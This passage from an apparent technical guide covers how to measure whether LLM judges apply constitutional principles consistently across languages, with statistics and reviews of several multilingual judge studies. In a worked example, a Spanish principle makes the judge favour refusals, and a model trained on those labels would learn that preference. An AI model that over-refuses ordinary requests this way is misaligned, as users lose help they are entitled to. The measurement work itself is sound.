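Suppose 1,000 pairs produce 100 flips, 50 in each direction. The effect on kappa depends on how the remaining 900 labels divide.

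| | Labels split evenly | 90% of labels on one side |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions pick side 1 | 450 | 850 |
| Both versions pick side 2 | 450 | 50 |
| English picks 1, Spanish picks 2 | 50 | 50 |
| English picks 2, Spanish picks 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 |

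The 0.44 reflects a real weakness. Suppose each pair contains one response that answers the request (side 1) and one that refuses (side 2). The judge prefers the refusal in 100 pairs under the English principle, and in 50 of those same pairs under the Spanish one. If the principle exists to decide when a model should refuse, the two versions agree on half of the cases that matter. The 90% agreement hides this because it also counts the other cases, which are easy.

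Kappa can also change with how the developer records the verdicts, even if the judge behaves the same way. If software shuffles the order of the responses, the refusal appears as A in about half the pairs and as B in the rest. A developer who records the verdicts as "A" and "B" will then find that the labels split evenly, and will get a kappa of about 0.80 for the same 1,000 verdicts. A kappa for preference pairs therefore means little unless the developer says what the two labels stand for. Labels such as "refusal" and "answer", or "reveals more" and "reveals less", are useful, but "A" and "B" are not.

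Lopsided labels are common in safety work. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' data, one judge, Command A, gave matching verdicts across six languages 98.67% of the time on whether advice was safe. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was only 0.09 because the judge called almost everything safe. GPT-4o mini's verdicts on the same question matched every time, but alpha is undefined there because the judge used only one label. Vishnubhotla and colleagues advise reporting raw and chance-corrected agreement together. This is sound advice because a low alpha on such data may rest on a handful of verdicts. When alpha is low, someone should still read the few cases the judge called unsafe.

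With more than two language versions, the developer can use Fleiss' kappa. For each preference pair, it uses the share of all possible pairings of versions that agree. If the English and Spanish versions give A and the German version gives B, only one of the three pairings agrees, so the preference pair scores 1/3. The average score over all preference pairs replaces p_o, and p_e is calculated from the pooled shares of the labels. Because the result is one number for all languages, it can't show which language differs from the rest, so the developer still has to report each language's flip rate against English beside it.

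Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For simple labels and a large sample, it is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. But alpha can also treat a 1 against a 5 on a 1-to-5 scale as a worse disagreement than a 1 against a 2, and it can handle missing verdicts. Han and Kim lost 1,219 of 88,704 verdicts, nearly all from one model whose answers hit the length limit. If Spanish answers hit such a limit more often than English ones, the remaining pairs may no longer be a fair sample, and no formula can correct for that.

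*Rating Roulette* treats an alpha of 0.8 as the desired threshold. A fixed threshold is hard to defend here because the two columns of the table differ so much at the same flip rate. All of these measures ignore changes in probability that don't flip the label, such as a drop from 0.80 to 0.55. Where the judge's probabilities are available, the developer should report both the average change and the average absolute change.

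### Noise, and flips that lean one way

Suppose the Spanish principle flips 10% of 1,000 labels, and running the identical English prompt again flips 4%. The gap of 6 points has a margin of error of about 2, so the translation clearly causes flips beyond those that come from rerunning the prompt. The share of pairs whose labels changed because of the translation is only roughly 6%.

Repeated runs disagree much more on some questions than on others. In Yagubyan's experiment, the average flip rate was 2.9% for 14 of the 29 questions and 23.6% for the other 15. Flips caused by translation may well fall on the same close pairs. To separate them from run-to-run variation, the developer can run each prompt several times in each language and compare the majority labels. In the experiment, a single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time on average, and it took 11 runs to reach 95%. For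 the close questions, even 50 runs were not always enough. Running everything 11 times would be expensive, so the extra runs should go to pairs that flipped at least once and a random sample of the rest.

The direction of the flips is more informative than their number. Imagine that 80 of the 100 flips go from the answering response to the refusal and 20 go the other way. Repeat-run noise cannot produce this pattern except by luck. Two runs of the same prompt are interchangeable, so a change from answer to refusal is exactly as likely as the reverse. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that balance. It ignores the 900 pairs that did not flip:

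(80 − 20)² / (80 + 20) = 3,600 / 100 = 36

If flips were equally likely in either direction, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 in 5% of tests and reach 36 in about one in 500 million. The Spanish wording makes the judge favour refusals, and a model trained on its labels would learn that preference. Again, the developer must record each verdict by what the chosen response does, such as refusing or answering. If the developer shuffled the responses and recorded verdicts as A or B, the same 100 flips would split roughly in half and the test would miss the preference.

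Yin could apply an exact version of this test to right and wrong verdicts because people had already established the better response in every pair. For GPT-4.1 mini, the published percentages imply that about 85 verdicts went from right to wrong when the pair was in Chinese, and about 33 went from wrong to right. Noise alone can't explain these flips, although Yin did not measure it by repeating identical prompts. The test's exact probabilities are too small, however, because Yin counted each item twice, once in each order, and two verdicts on one item are not independent. Han and Kim handled this problem by resampling whole dialogues, keeping all the verdicts on a dialogue together.

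An English rewording can also push a judge towards refusals, so a lopsided split does not prove that the language is responsible. Running the same test on the reworded English principle will show whether rewording alone produces a similar split. An even split can still hide differences caused by the translation. If 50 flips go each way and the flip rate is well above the repeat-run disagreement, the Spanish principle may be stricter about medical requests and more lenient about legal ones. Breaking the flips down by topic can reveal this if there are enough of them.

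### How many pairs

The margin of error for a flip rate f measured on N pairs is about 1.96 × √(f(1 − f) / N). For a flip rate of 10%, this is 1.9 points with 1,000 pairs and 5.9 points with 100. A developer needs four times as many pairs to halve the margin. If a test with 100 pairs measures 10%, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 16%, and the low end of that range is no higher than the repeat-run disagreement in the example. The Wilson interval, which Yin reported for every flip rate, is more accurate for small samples. For 10 flips in 100 pairs, it runs from 5.5% to 17.4%.

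Whether a test can show that labels flip more often in one direction depends on the number of flips as well as their proportions. If eight labels flip one way and two the other, McNemar's statistic is 3.6, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 80 and 20, the proportions are the same but the statistic is 36. A hundred pairs of labels will usually contain too few flips to show a difference in direction unless the translation is bad.

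Dividing the pairs among several principles makes the estimate for each one less precise. If 1,000 pairs are divided among sixteen principles, each has about 62, and the margin of error for a 10% flip rate is more than 7 points. Sixty-two pairs are enough to catch a principle such as the German "sicherere" if the judge misreads it on, say, 40% of pairs, but not enough to rank the principles by how well they translate. Sixteen separate tests at the 5% level are also more likely than not to produce at least one false alarm. Han and Kim corrected for this with Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence from each test when there are several.

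They also published their hypotheses, measures and exclusion rules 12 minutes before they sent the first request. This takes little effort and protects against the common temptation to look at many languages, principles and judges and report the combination with the most striking difference.

Averages over several judges can also mislead. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* compared English prompts with prompts in the language of the judged text. On a 1-to-5 scale, the translated prompts raised the mean score from Google's Gemma 3 by 0.83 points and lowered the mean from Cohere's Aya Expanse by 0.32. The average of the two changes is a rise of about 0.26, which doesn't match the change for either judge.

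### What to report

Someone who reads the results should be able to repeat the test and to judge how far it applies to another constitution. A report needs to state:

- the judge's exact version, its temperature, whether it reasons before the verdict, and the dates of the runs, because providers change models behind the same name;
- the full text of the principle in every language and who translated it, with the language of the judge instructions, the judged text and the reasoning;
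- where the preference pairs came from, how many of them only the principle can decide, and who or what translated and checked them;
- the flip rate for each change of language, with its margin of error, separately for each judge and, if the numbers allow, for each principle;
- repeat-run disagreement in each language, as the share of pairs on which two identical runs differ;
- the flip rates for the English rewording and the second translation, on the same pairs;
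- how often the pick changes when the responses swap places, in each language, and how the count treats ties;
- what the two sides of each label stand for and what share of labels falls on each, with raw agreement next to kappa or alpha;
- the number of flips in each direction and the result of McNemar's test;
- the average change in the label's probability, where the judge supplies one;
- the number of missing or unreadable verdicts in each language;
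- how many people labelled pairs, in which languages, how well they read them and how often they agreed with one another, and which languages nobody checked;
- which parts of the analysis the developer fixed before seeing any results.

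## What happens when only the judged text is translated

A developer with an English constitution and users who write in Hindi or Telugu will often leave the principle and the judge instructions in English and have the judge read the conversations in their original languages. This is the "text only" run from the previous section. Researchers have studied it more than the other arrangements, partly because it needs only a data set that already exists in several languages. Their experiments use general instructions, such as deciding whether an answer is correct, rather than principles from a constitution. The results therefore describe how consistent a judge is when the language of the text changes, but they are weaker evidence about how it would apply a particular principle.

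### Five judges and a kappa of 0.3

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) reported an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3 across languages, a figure that later work often cites. The study used five tasks and 25 languages, though each task covered only some of the languages. The judges assessed answers to reading-comprehension questions, solutions to school maths problems, translations, summaries, and the next line of a dialogue. The prompt was in English and named the language of the material. The judge wrote a one- or two-sentence justification and then answered "correct" or "incorrect", or in other runs gave a grade from 1 to 5.

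The five judges were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and Cohere's Aya Expanse, which Cohere trained to work in many languages. All are now old, and GPT-3.5 was already dated when the paper came out.

Agreement with the English verdicts was lower in low-resource languages, which have little text in models' training data. On the reading questions, the kappa between English and Spanish or German verdicts ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On the maths problems, it fell as low as 0.002 for Telugu. Neither size nor multilingual training reliably helped. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, was no more consistent than the general models, and on one task the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than the 72-billion-parameter one.

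The average of 0.3 is on the high side. The plain mean of the 25 published kappas for yes/no verdicts is 0.24, and for grades it is 0.17. The average also shouldn't include the translation task, where the judged text differs by language. A reference translation into Hebrew may be worse than the one into Czech, so different verdicts need not be inconsistent. Without that task, the mean for yes/no verdicts rises to 0.27.

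A larger problem is that Fu and Liu had the judges assess only the data sets' own reference answers, because wrong answers that match across languages are hard to find. Every verdict should therefore have been "correct", and most were. As the previous section explained, kappa falls when nearly all labels are the same, so a low value here could occur with many flips or very few.

The published figures are enough to find out which. Since every answer is right, a judge's accuracy is also the share p of verdicts that say "correct". With two possible labels, the agreement that chance would produce is p² + (1 − p)². Rearranging the formula for kappa then gives the raw agreement, which is the share of answers on which two languages chosen at random receive the same verdict:

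p_o = p_e + κ × (1 − p_e)

On the reading questions, GPT-3.5 had an accuracy of 97.67% and a kappa of 0.14:

p_e = 0.9767² + 0.0233² = 0.954
p_o = 0.954 + 0.14 × 0.046 = 0.96

Llama 3.3 had an accuracy of 79.03% and a kappa of 0.07:

p_e = 0.7903² + 0.2097² = 0.669
p_o = 0.669 + 0.07 × 0.331 = 0.69

| Judge and task (yes/no verdicts) | Answers accepted | Kappa | Agreement expected by chance | Implied raw agreement |
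|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading questions | 97.7% | 0.14 | 95.4% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3, reading questions | 79.0% | 0.07 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o, reading questions | 92.0% | 0.37 | 85.3% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 54.8% | 79.3% |

Kappa is very low for both models on the reading questions, but only Llama often changed its verdict between languages. GPT-3.5 gave different verdicts in two languages about 4% of the time. Its kappa is near zero because it rejected few answers, and mostly different ones in each language. These are real mistakes, and they seem to depend on the language, but a developer who used the labels would get few bad ones.

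Llama 3.3 changed its verdict on 31% of answers when only the answer was translated. A judge that rejected a fifth of the answers at random in every language would have changed 33%, so Llama's rejections had almost nothing to do with which answer it was reading. Some of the changes could have occurred because Llama is much stricter in some languages than in others, for example in Thai than in German. We can't tell, because the published accuracy pools all eleven languages.

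Fu and Liu call GPT-4o the most consistent of the five judges, and it is by kappa, but GPT-3.5 had higher raw agreement on the reading questions. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.54 on summaries is the highest they report for any judge and task, yet its flip rate there was 21%, about five times that of GPT-3.5 in the first row.

The same calculation for all 25 combinations of judge and task gives an average flip rate of about 22%, ranging from 4% to 42%. These rates still support Fu and Liu's conclusion that the judges were inconsistent, but the kappa of 0.3 is a poor guide to how many labels would change. Some of the 22% is probably ordinary variation between runs, and Fu and Liu report no repeated runs of identical prompts that would show how much.

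Two of Fu and Liu's results bear on how to write a rule. Yes/no verdicts were generally more consistent than grades, partly because Fleiss' kappa counts even neighbouring grades as a full disagreement. More detail in the rule did not reliably improve consistency. When GPT-4o graded reading answers with an explanation, its kappa was 0.32 under a general rubric and 0.22 under one with detailed rules for every grade. They also tried a majority vote among three judges, which a later section covers.

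### Newer judges, with half of the answers wrong

A test that includes wrong answers avoids the problem of lopsided labels. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) paired each of 311 multiple-choice exam questions, in 23 languages, once with its correct answer and once with a wrong answer that was the same in every language. The judge decided whether each proposed answer was right, and its instructions stayed in English.

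Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, returns probabilities for the possible verdicts, like the judge in Bai and colleagues' method. It produces no text and costs a small fraction of what a large language model does. Liu and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 and with Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model.

| Judge | Same verdict as in English, average of 22 languages | Fleiss' kappa, all 23 languages |
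|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97.8% | 0.95 |
| Jev | 93.4% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 0.63 |

These kappas are far above 0.3, but better judges explain only part of the difference. With labels split about evenly, Jev's kappa of 0.81 corresponds to a raw agreement of roughly 90%. GPT-4o had about the same raw agreement on Fu and Liu's reading questions, but its kappa there was 0.37, so comparing the two kappas directly would greatly overstate the improvement.

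GPT-6.1's 0.95 seems to be a real advance, but it may not carry over to a constitution. Exam questions have right answers, and a judge that gets nearly all of them right in every language must also give mostly the same verdicts in every language. GPT-6.1's accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, was 97.3% in English and 93.1% in Yoruba, its weakest language. Jev's was 93.6% in English and 74.9% in Yoruba. So the test mostly measures how well the judge knows the material in each language. A principle such as "Choose the response that is more respectful" has no answer key, and knowing more physics in Yoruba would not make a judge apply it more consistently.

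Low-resource languages also vary widely around the average. Jev's verdicts matched its English ones 96.8% of the time in Albanian and 77.5% in Yoruba. A developer who adds a language therefore can't rely on the label "low-resource" to predict how often verdicts will differ from the English ones.

### Are judges more lenient in low-resource languages?

When Jev's verdicts in low-resource languages differed from its English ones, they were usually worse. On average, 10.5% of its verdicts went from right to wrong, and 1.4% went from wrong to right. In most of the new errors, Jev accepted a wrong answer that it had correctly rejected in English. These errors made up 8.25% of Jev's verdicts in low-resource languages, compared with about 2% in better-resourced ones. For GPT-6.1, the rate in low-resource languages was 1.03%.

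Liu and colleagues mention earlier evidence that judges give more lenient ratings in lower-resource languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) reports this evidence, from eight models that scored the same requests and responses in 23 languages. Professional translators had translated the English originals into the other 22 languages. Four of the models were ordinary language models given a rubric and a scale from 1 to 5. The other four were reward models, which do the same job as the preference model in constitutional AI.

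The finding holds up, but not all of the evidence isolates the effect of the judged text. The prompted judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the most and least generously scored languages, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. But Zhou and colleagues had also translated the rubric into each language, so those differences may come from the rubric, the judged text or both. The reward models had no rubric, so they test the effect of the text more cleanly, and they showed the same pattern more strongly. Their scores tended to be higher for languages that appear less in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages (rank correlation −0.81).

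Translators could have caused a little of this by tidying up bad responses, and the reward models did give English the lowest average score. But tidying up would not explain why Hindi scored higher than Italian.

Zhou and colleagues propose that models give higher scores when they are less certain. Languages in which the text was more surprising to the underlying model did receive higher scores. However, Zhou and colleagues measured surprise as a total over the whole text, which also grows when the model's tokenizer splits the text into more tokens. Surprise per token was almost the same in all 23 languages. Within a single language, chat responses that were more surprising to the model usually received lower scores. Something about the language itself raises the score, but the cause is still unclear.

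Higher scores matter most when a developer accepts or rejects responses by a fixed cut-off. Zhou and colleagues set the cut-off so that about half of all responses passed, and the share that passed differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. In one case, a response accepted the premise of "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", and a reward model failed the English version with a score of −4.51 but passed the Ukrainian version with +3.57.

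In both languages, though, the model preferred the better response, which challenged the premise. The evaluators usually picked the better of two responses more than 90% of the time, even in languages with very different average scores. Constitutional training uses such picks, so an equal shift in both responses' scores would not harm it, but the shift is not entirely equal. After Zhou and colleagues removed each language's average, 18.8% of the remaining variation in scores was specific to particular responses in particular languages, and such variation can reverse a close pick.

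Jev's results fit the pattern of leniency only loosely. The two studies use "low-resource" differently. Hindi and Arabic, which received some of the highest scores from Zhou and colleagues' models, are in the high-resource group of Liu and colleagues' exam data, while Jev was most lenient in languages such as Yoruba, Odia and Burmese. Qwen3.8-27B, by contrast, became stricter, and its new errors were mainly rejections of correct answers in all three resource groups. GPT-6.1 had little bias either way. Developers should therefore test whether a judge is too lenient or too strict in each language.

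*MM-Eval*, a benchmark for AI judges and reward models, also suggests that these evaluators are unfair across languages, but it does not settle the direction of the unfairness. It has test items in 18 languages and a separate consistency test in 122. Its designers wrote the items around problems specific to multilingual work instead of translating an English benchmark. They tested both scores and choices between responses, and concluded that the evaluators were unfair and inconsistent in lower-resourced languages. Because the main items are not translations of one another, they cannot measure language flips as the other tests do.

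### Which criteria hold up

The evidence so far concerns correctness and overall quality, but a constitution also contains other kinds of criteria. Vishnubhotla and colleagues offer the best comparison of different criteria. Their six judges answered six yes/no questions about each response, such as whether it refuses, gives enough warnings or is safe. One set of 56 conversations concerned violence, self-harm and crime. In the other set of 300, people wanted advice or a decision in a regulated field, such as whether someone qualifies for a credit card. The French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu versions came from Google Translate.

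The table shows how consistent each judge was across the six languages. Alpha is the median across judges, excluding GPT-4o mini where it gave the same label every time. The raw figure is for the least consistent judge.

| Criterion | Violence: median alpha | Violence: lowest raw agreement | Regulated advice: median alpha | Regulated advice: lowest raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the response refuse? | 0.92 | 93.7% | 0.16 | 99.4% |
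| Is it helpful? | 0.94 | 73.3% | 0.45 | 89.0% |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.83 | 70.3% | 0.74 | 81.6% |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 0.79 | 76.8% | 0.74 | 70.3% |
| Is it safe? | 0.76 | 84.6% | 0.46 | 80.0% |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.47 | 58.5% | 0.20 | 86.9% |

Refusal is the criterion the judges apply most consistently. In the violence set, where some responses refuse and others don't, every judge had an alpha of at least 0.86. The alpha of 0.16 for advice also comes from lopsided labels, since almost no response refused.

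Verdicts on cultural sensitivity were the least consistent across languages. On violence, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict in two languages only 58.5% of the time. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read its verdicts and found that it applied the criterion in several senses, sometimes checking only whether the response mentioned local details and sometimes whether it contained stereotypes. The word "explanation" was also open to several readings, which may be why one judge was inconsistent on it while the others did well.

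One flip shows how a criterion can fail even when its wording covers the case. A user gave the financial details of a woman in Nairobi and asked for her credit score. The response gave only a predicted score between 700 and 750. Gemini labeled this safe in English. In Hindi, it labeled the same response unsafe because the response gave a definite answer in a regulated field without a disclaimer. The English criterion listed advice in regulated fields as an example of unsafe content, and the human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict. So the English labels are not always the right standard for the other languages, even when the criterion and the original conversation are both in English.

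For advice, the choice of judge affected the safety verdict more than the language did. Different judges gave the same verdict on 74% to 79% of responses, depending on the language, and their alpha was around zero or slightly negative. Each judge gave the same verdict across languages on at least 80% of responses. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, while the others called most of it safe. The judges seem to disagree about what "unsafe" means, even in English. Some of the changes in verdict between languages are noise, because the judges ran at their default temperatures, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not measure how often verdicts change between repeat runs.

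Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, draw a similar line between surface features and features that require following a whole conversation. Six models wrote customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from the same specifications, and GPT-5 mini, with an English prompt, scored 100 dialogues from each model in each language. Chung and Freienthal ranked the six models in each language and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite ones. For grammar, readability and fluency, tau was 0.62 or higher. For coherence, it was −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. Chung and Freienthal conclude that judges cannot assess coherence across languages without separate calibration.

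The paper's average scores contradict this. In all three languages, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 have the highest coherence scores, followed by Llama 3.3 and then Mixtral, with Command R and the small Llama 3.1 at the bottom. Tau calculated from those averages is between 0.83 and 0.87 for the three pairs of languages. An appendix also describes the Finnish and Hungarian rankings as stable, which contradicts the main text. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the result is not evidence that coherence is a fragile criterion.

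The design would also make instability hard to interpret. The models wrote new dialogues in each language instead of translating the same ones, so a change in ranking could mean that a model writes worse Estonian. Every model's grammar score was lower in Estonian than in Finnish or Hungarian, which may be because the judge was stricter in Estonian or because the models wrote it less well. Three native speakers who rated 100 of the Estonian dialogues complained that many phrases sounded like translations from English.

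Apart from coherence, the criteria that judges apply consistently across translations are mostly ones a reader could check by pointing to a sentence, such as whether the response refuses or gives a reason for its decision. "Enough warnings" is a borderline case because a reader can point to a warning, but whether there are enough is a matter of degree. Command A gave the same verdict on it in only 70% of comparisons for advice. Judges apply factual correctness consistently when they are strong in the language. They applied "safe" fairly consistently for violence but much less so for financial or legal advice, and hardly any judge applied "culturally sensitive" consistently.

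The personal information principle from the running example should be among the more consistent across languages in a case like Marta's parcel. Elena's phone number has the same digits in a Hindi response, and a judge only has to notice it. The language of the conversation is more likely to change the label when the judge has to decide whether "she works at the pharmacy" counts as personal information, which is closer to deciding what counts as safe advice. A developer would have to check these predictions, because none of these experiments tested a privacy rule.

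## What happens when the principle is translated

The experiments in the previous section mostly kept the rule in English and changed the language of the conversation, whereas translating a constitution changes the language of the rule and may leave the conversation as it was. Han and Kim come closest to testing the effect of translating the rule. They had six judges apply Korean and English versions of the same rules to the same 204 Korean support dialogues. Sixty of the dialogues were translated from an existing English collection, and the other 144 were short cases designed to test the limits of each rule.

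### Twelve rules for a counsellor

The rules describe what a counsellor should do, such as asking about the client's situation before giving advice. Han and Kim phrased each of the twelve rules in four ways. In shortened form, the rule about ending a conversation reads:

- affirmative: The counsellor sums up the conversation in the last turn.
- negated: The counsellor does not end the last turn without summing up the conversation.
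- conditional: Unless the client has declined a summary, the counsellor sums up the conversation in the last turn.
- exception: The counsellor sums up the conversation in the last turn. This does not apply if the client has declined a summary.

The affirmative and negated versions should mean the same thing, and so should the conditional and exception versions. The judges were inexpensive models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For each rule, a judge wrote one sentence of reasoning and answered "met", "violated" or "not applicable".

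Judges from different companies agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.687 when the rules were in Korean and 0.745 when they were in English. The gap of 0.058 is small but statistically significant (95% interval 0.045 to 0.072), and nearly all of it comes from rules that are not plain affirmative statements.

| Phrasing | Ordinary dialogues, Korean rule | Ordinary dialogues, English rule | Constructed cases, Korean rule | Constructed cases, English rule |
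|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Negated | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Conditional | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Exception | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

These kappas measure agreement between different judges, so they show how much room a Korean rule leaves for different readings. Language flips, where the same judge changes its verdict between the Korean and English versions of a rule, measure the effect of translation more directly. They occurred in 10.8% of cases for affirmative rules and in 15.0% to 15.7% for the other three phrasings.

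Rewriting a rule within the same language had about as large an effect as translating it. Going from the affirmative to the negated version changed 14.1% of verdicts in Korean and 12.1% in English, and going from the conditional to the exception version changed 14.9% in Korean and 11.0% in English. These rewrites are drastic, so the comparison doesn't show that translation adds nothing to ordinary sensitivity to wording. All twelve negated rules are double negatives of the form "does not do X without doing Y". Replacing "choose" with "pick" would presumably change far fewer verdicts.

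Han and Kim argue that when a judge gives different verdicts on two versions of a principle with the same meaning, at least one verdict must be wrong. That holds only if the versions are truly equivalent, which is doubtful for some dialogues. If the counsellor gives no advice, a rule against giving advice without first asking a question is clearly satisfied, but the affirmative version, which requires a question before the first piece of advice, could be judged either satisfied or not applicable.

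### How many of the flips are noise

For the prompts that they repeated, Han and Kim report each judge's agreement with itself as a Fleiss' kappa, which ranges from 0.74 to 0.97 and is not directly comparable with a flip rate. It does give an upper limit on repeat-run disagreement. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

disagreement = (1 − κ) × (1 − p_e)

With three possible verdicts, the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is at least 1/3. Two runs therefore disagree on at most (1 − κ) × 2/3 of verdicts. For GPT-5.4 nano, the least stable judge, that limit is 0.262 × 2/3, or 17.5%.

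| Judge | Verdicts that changed with the rule's language | Repeat-run disagreement, at most | Changed when reworded in Korean | Changed when reworded in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7.9% | 1.9% | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.3% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15.4% | 4.2% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 12.7% | 9.7% | 14.6% | 7.3% |
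| GPT-5.4 nano | 20.9% | 17.5% | 24.3% | 9.7% |

For the two Gemini models, changing the language altered at least three times as many verdicts as running the same prompt again. For GPT-5.4 nano, random variation between runs could explain most of the changed verdicts. This comparison is rough because Han and Kim repeated only 36 of the constructed cases, while the language results appear to include the ordinary dialogues too. The two columns on rewording cover only the constructed cases. Five of the six judges were less consistent under rewording in Korean than in English.

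### Correct evidence, wrong verdict

Agreement between companies was lower in Korean mainly on five of the twelve negated rules. For the rule about a closing summary, kappa was −0.05 in Korean and 0.58 in English. For a rule about recommending professional help, it was 0.11 and 0.92. The two languages were closer on the other seven rules, and agreement was higher in Korean on four of them. Each kappa is based on only 12 cases, so the exact values mean little. All twelve rules use the same double negative, so that construction cannot be the whole cause.

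Han and Kim looked more closely at the closing summary. In 25 combinations of judge and case, the verdict changed between the affirmative and negated rules in Korean but not in English. In 23 of these, the verdict under the negated Korean rule was the opposite of the other three. In one example, where the counsellor's last turn summed up the conversation, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "met" under both English versions and the affirmative Korean one. Under the negated Korean version, it answered "violated" and gave the summary as its reason, so it described the dialogue correctly but applied the rule in reverse.

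In the parcel example, a judge that made this mistake would write that response B reveals Elena's phone number and then choose B. Someone who checked only the reasoning would find an accurate description of the response, but the label would reward the disclosure that the principle forbids.

The running example, "Choose the response that does not disclose any personal information", contains a single negation, while Han and Kim tested only double negations. A single negation is probably easier for a judge to apply. Stronger models also seem to make the mistake less often. Claude Opus 5.5, which Han and Kim ran as a reference, changed its verdict between the affirmative and negated versions in 3.5% of the constructed cases in Korean and in none in English. Size alone may not explain the difference, because Opus could reason at length before answering, which the other judges mostly could not,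 and 9.5% of its verdicts were missing.

Asking for a reason before the verdict raised the kappa between judges from different companies on the constructed cases, from 0.55 to 0.64 with Korean rules and from 0.71 to 0.78 with English ones. The judge writes no reasoning in the simplest form of Bai and colleagues' method, so the lower figures may be the better guide to that version. Adding one example dialogue that satisfies the rule and one that breaks it also raised agreement on negated rules, but did not narrow the gap between the languages.

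The study has serious limits besides its lack of human labels. Claude wrote the rules, their translations, the examples and the constructed cases, and no person reviewed them before the experiment. Two of the judges were also Claude models. When Han and Kim excluded these two from the main result, the gap grew (0.645 with Korean rules against 0.731 with English ones), so it is not explained by Claude judges having an advantage on material Claude wrote. The results cover only one pair of languages, one kind of conversation and mostly small models, and they also include the effect of translating the judge instructions.

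### The same requirements in five languages

Mahmood and colleagues tested more languages but used a cruder measure. Their judges checked software written by three AI systems, deciding whether it met each of 365 requirements across 55 tasks. The requirements, the judge's instructions and its written justifications were in English, Arabic, Turkish, Chinese or Hindi, while the software stayed the same.

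| Requirements judged satisfied | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.7% | 9.1% | 17.7% | 35.2% | 12.3% | 3.2% |
| Arabic | 26.2% | 18.4% | 14.5% | 51.7% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Turkish | 40.5% | 20.7% | 16.0% | 40.3% | 13.3% | 4.0% |
| Chinese | 41.5% | 9.1% | 13.1% | 36.7% | 14.1% | 3.7% |
| Hindi | 44.0% | 23.3% | 13.3% | 53.2% | 17.8% | 4.1% |

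Moving from English to Arabic made GPT-4o much stricter and Gemini much more lenient. No single property of Arabic, or of the Arabic translation, can easily explain changes in opposite directions. Mahmood and colleagues call the judge with the highest pass rate in a language the strongest, but a judge that accepted every requirement would rank first by that standard. They had no human verdicts for comparison, so GPT-5.4's 9.1% pass rate in English may be closer to the truth than GPT-4o's 44.7%. The six judges barely agreed with one another in any language (Fleiss' kappa was 0.22 in English and between 0.17 and 0.23 in the other languages).

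Comparing pass rates also understates the number of flips, because a change from "satisfied" to "not satisfied" cancels out a change the other way. Mahmood and colleagues give pass rates for six types of requirement, which allows a better lower limit on the flip rate. From English to Arabic, GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 46% to 66% on requirements about loading data and fell from 59% to 15% on requirements about measuring a model's performance. If a type's pass rate moves by 20 points, at least 20% of its verdicts must have changed. Adding up these minimums over all 365 requirements gives a flip rate of at least 27%, although the overall pass rate moved by only about 18 points. Between English and Hindi, GPT-4o's overall pass rate is almost the same (44.7% and 44.0%), but the same calculation gives a flip rate of at least 7%.

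Replacing the translated judge instructions with English ones nearly halved GPT-4o's pass rate in Hindi but made no difference in Arabic. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o has seen more Arabic than Hindi in training and therefore depends less on having its instructions in Arabic. That would explain why the switch made no difference in Arabic, but not why the judge was so much stricter in Arabic than in English. The requirements were in Arabic in both runs, so their language is more likely to be the cause of that strictness. In Hindi, the drop seems to come from combining Hindi requirements with English instructions. The Hindi result matters to a developer who plans to translate only the principle, because that would produce the same kind of mixed prompt.

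### Misreading, mistranslation and defaults

Suppose a judge picks A in the parcel example under the English principle and B under the Spanish one. It may have misread a good translation, as Haiku did with the Korean summary rule, and the developer would have to reword the principle. It may have read both versions correctly, in which case the translation means something different from the original and the developer would have to correct it. Or the principle may leave a question open, such as whether a workplace that any customer can see counts as personal information, and the judge may answer it differently in Spanish. The developer would then have to answer that question in the principle.

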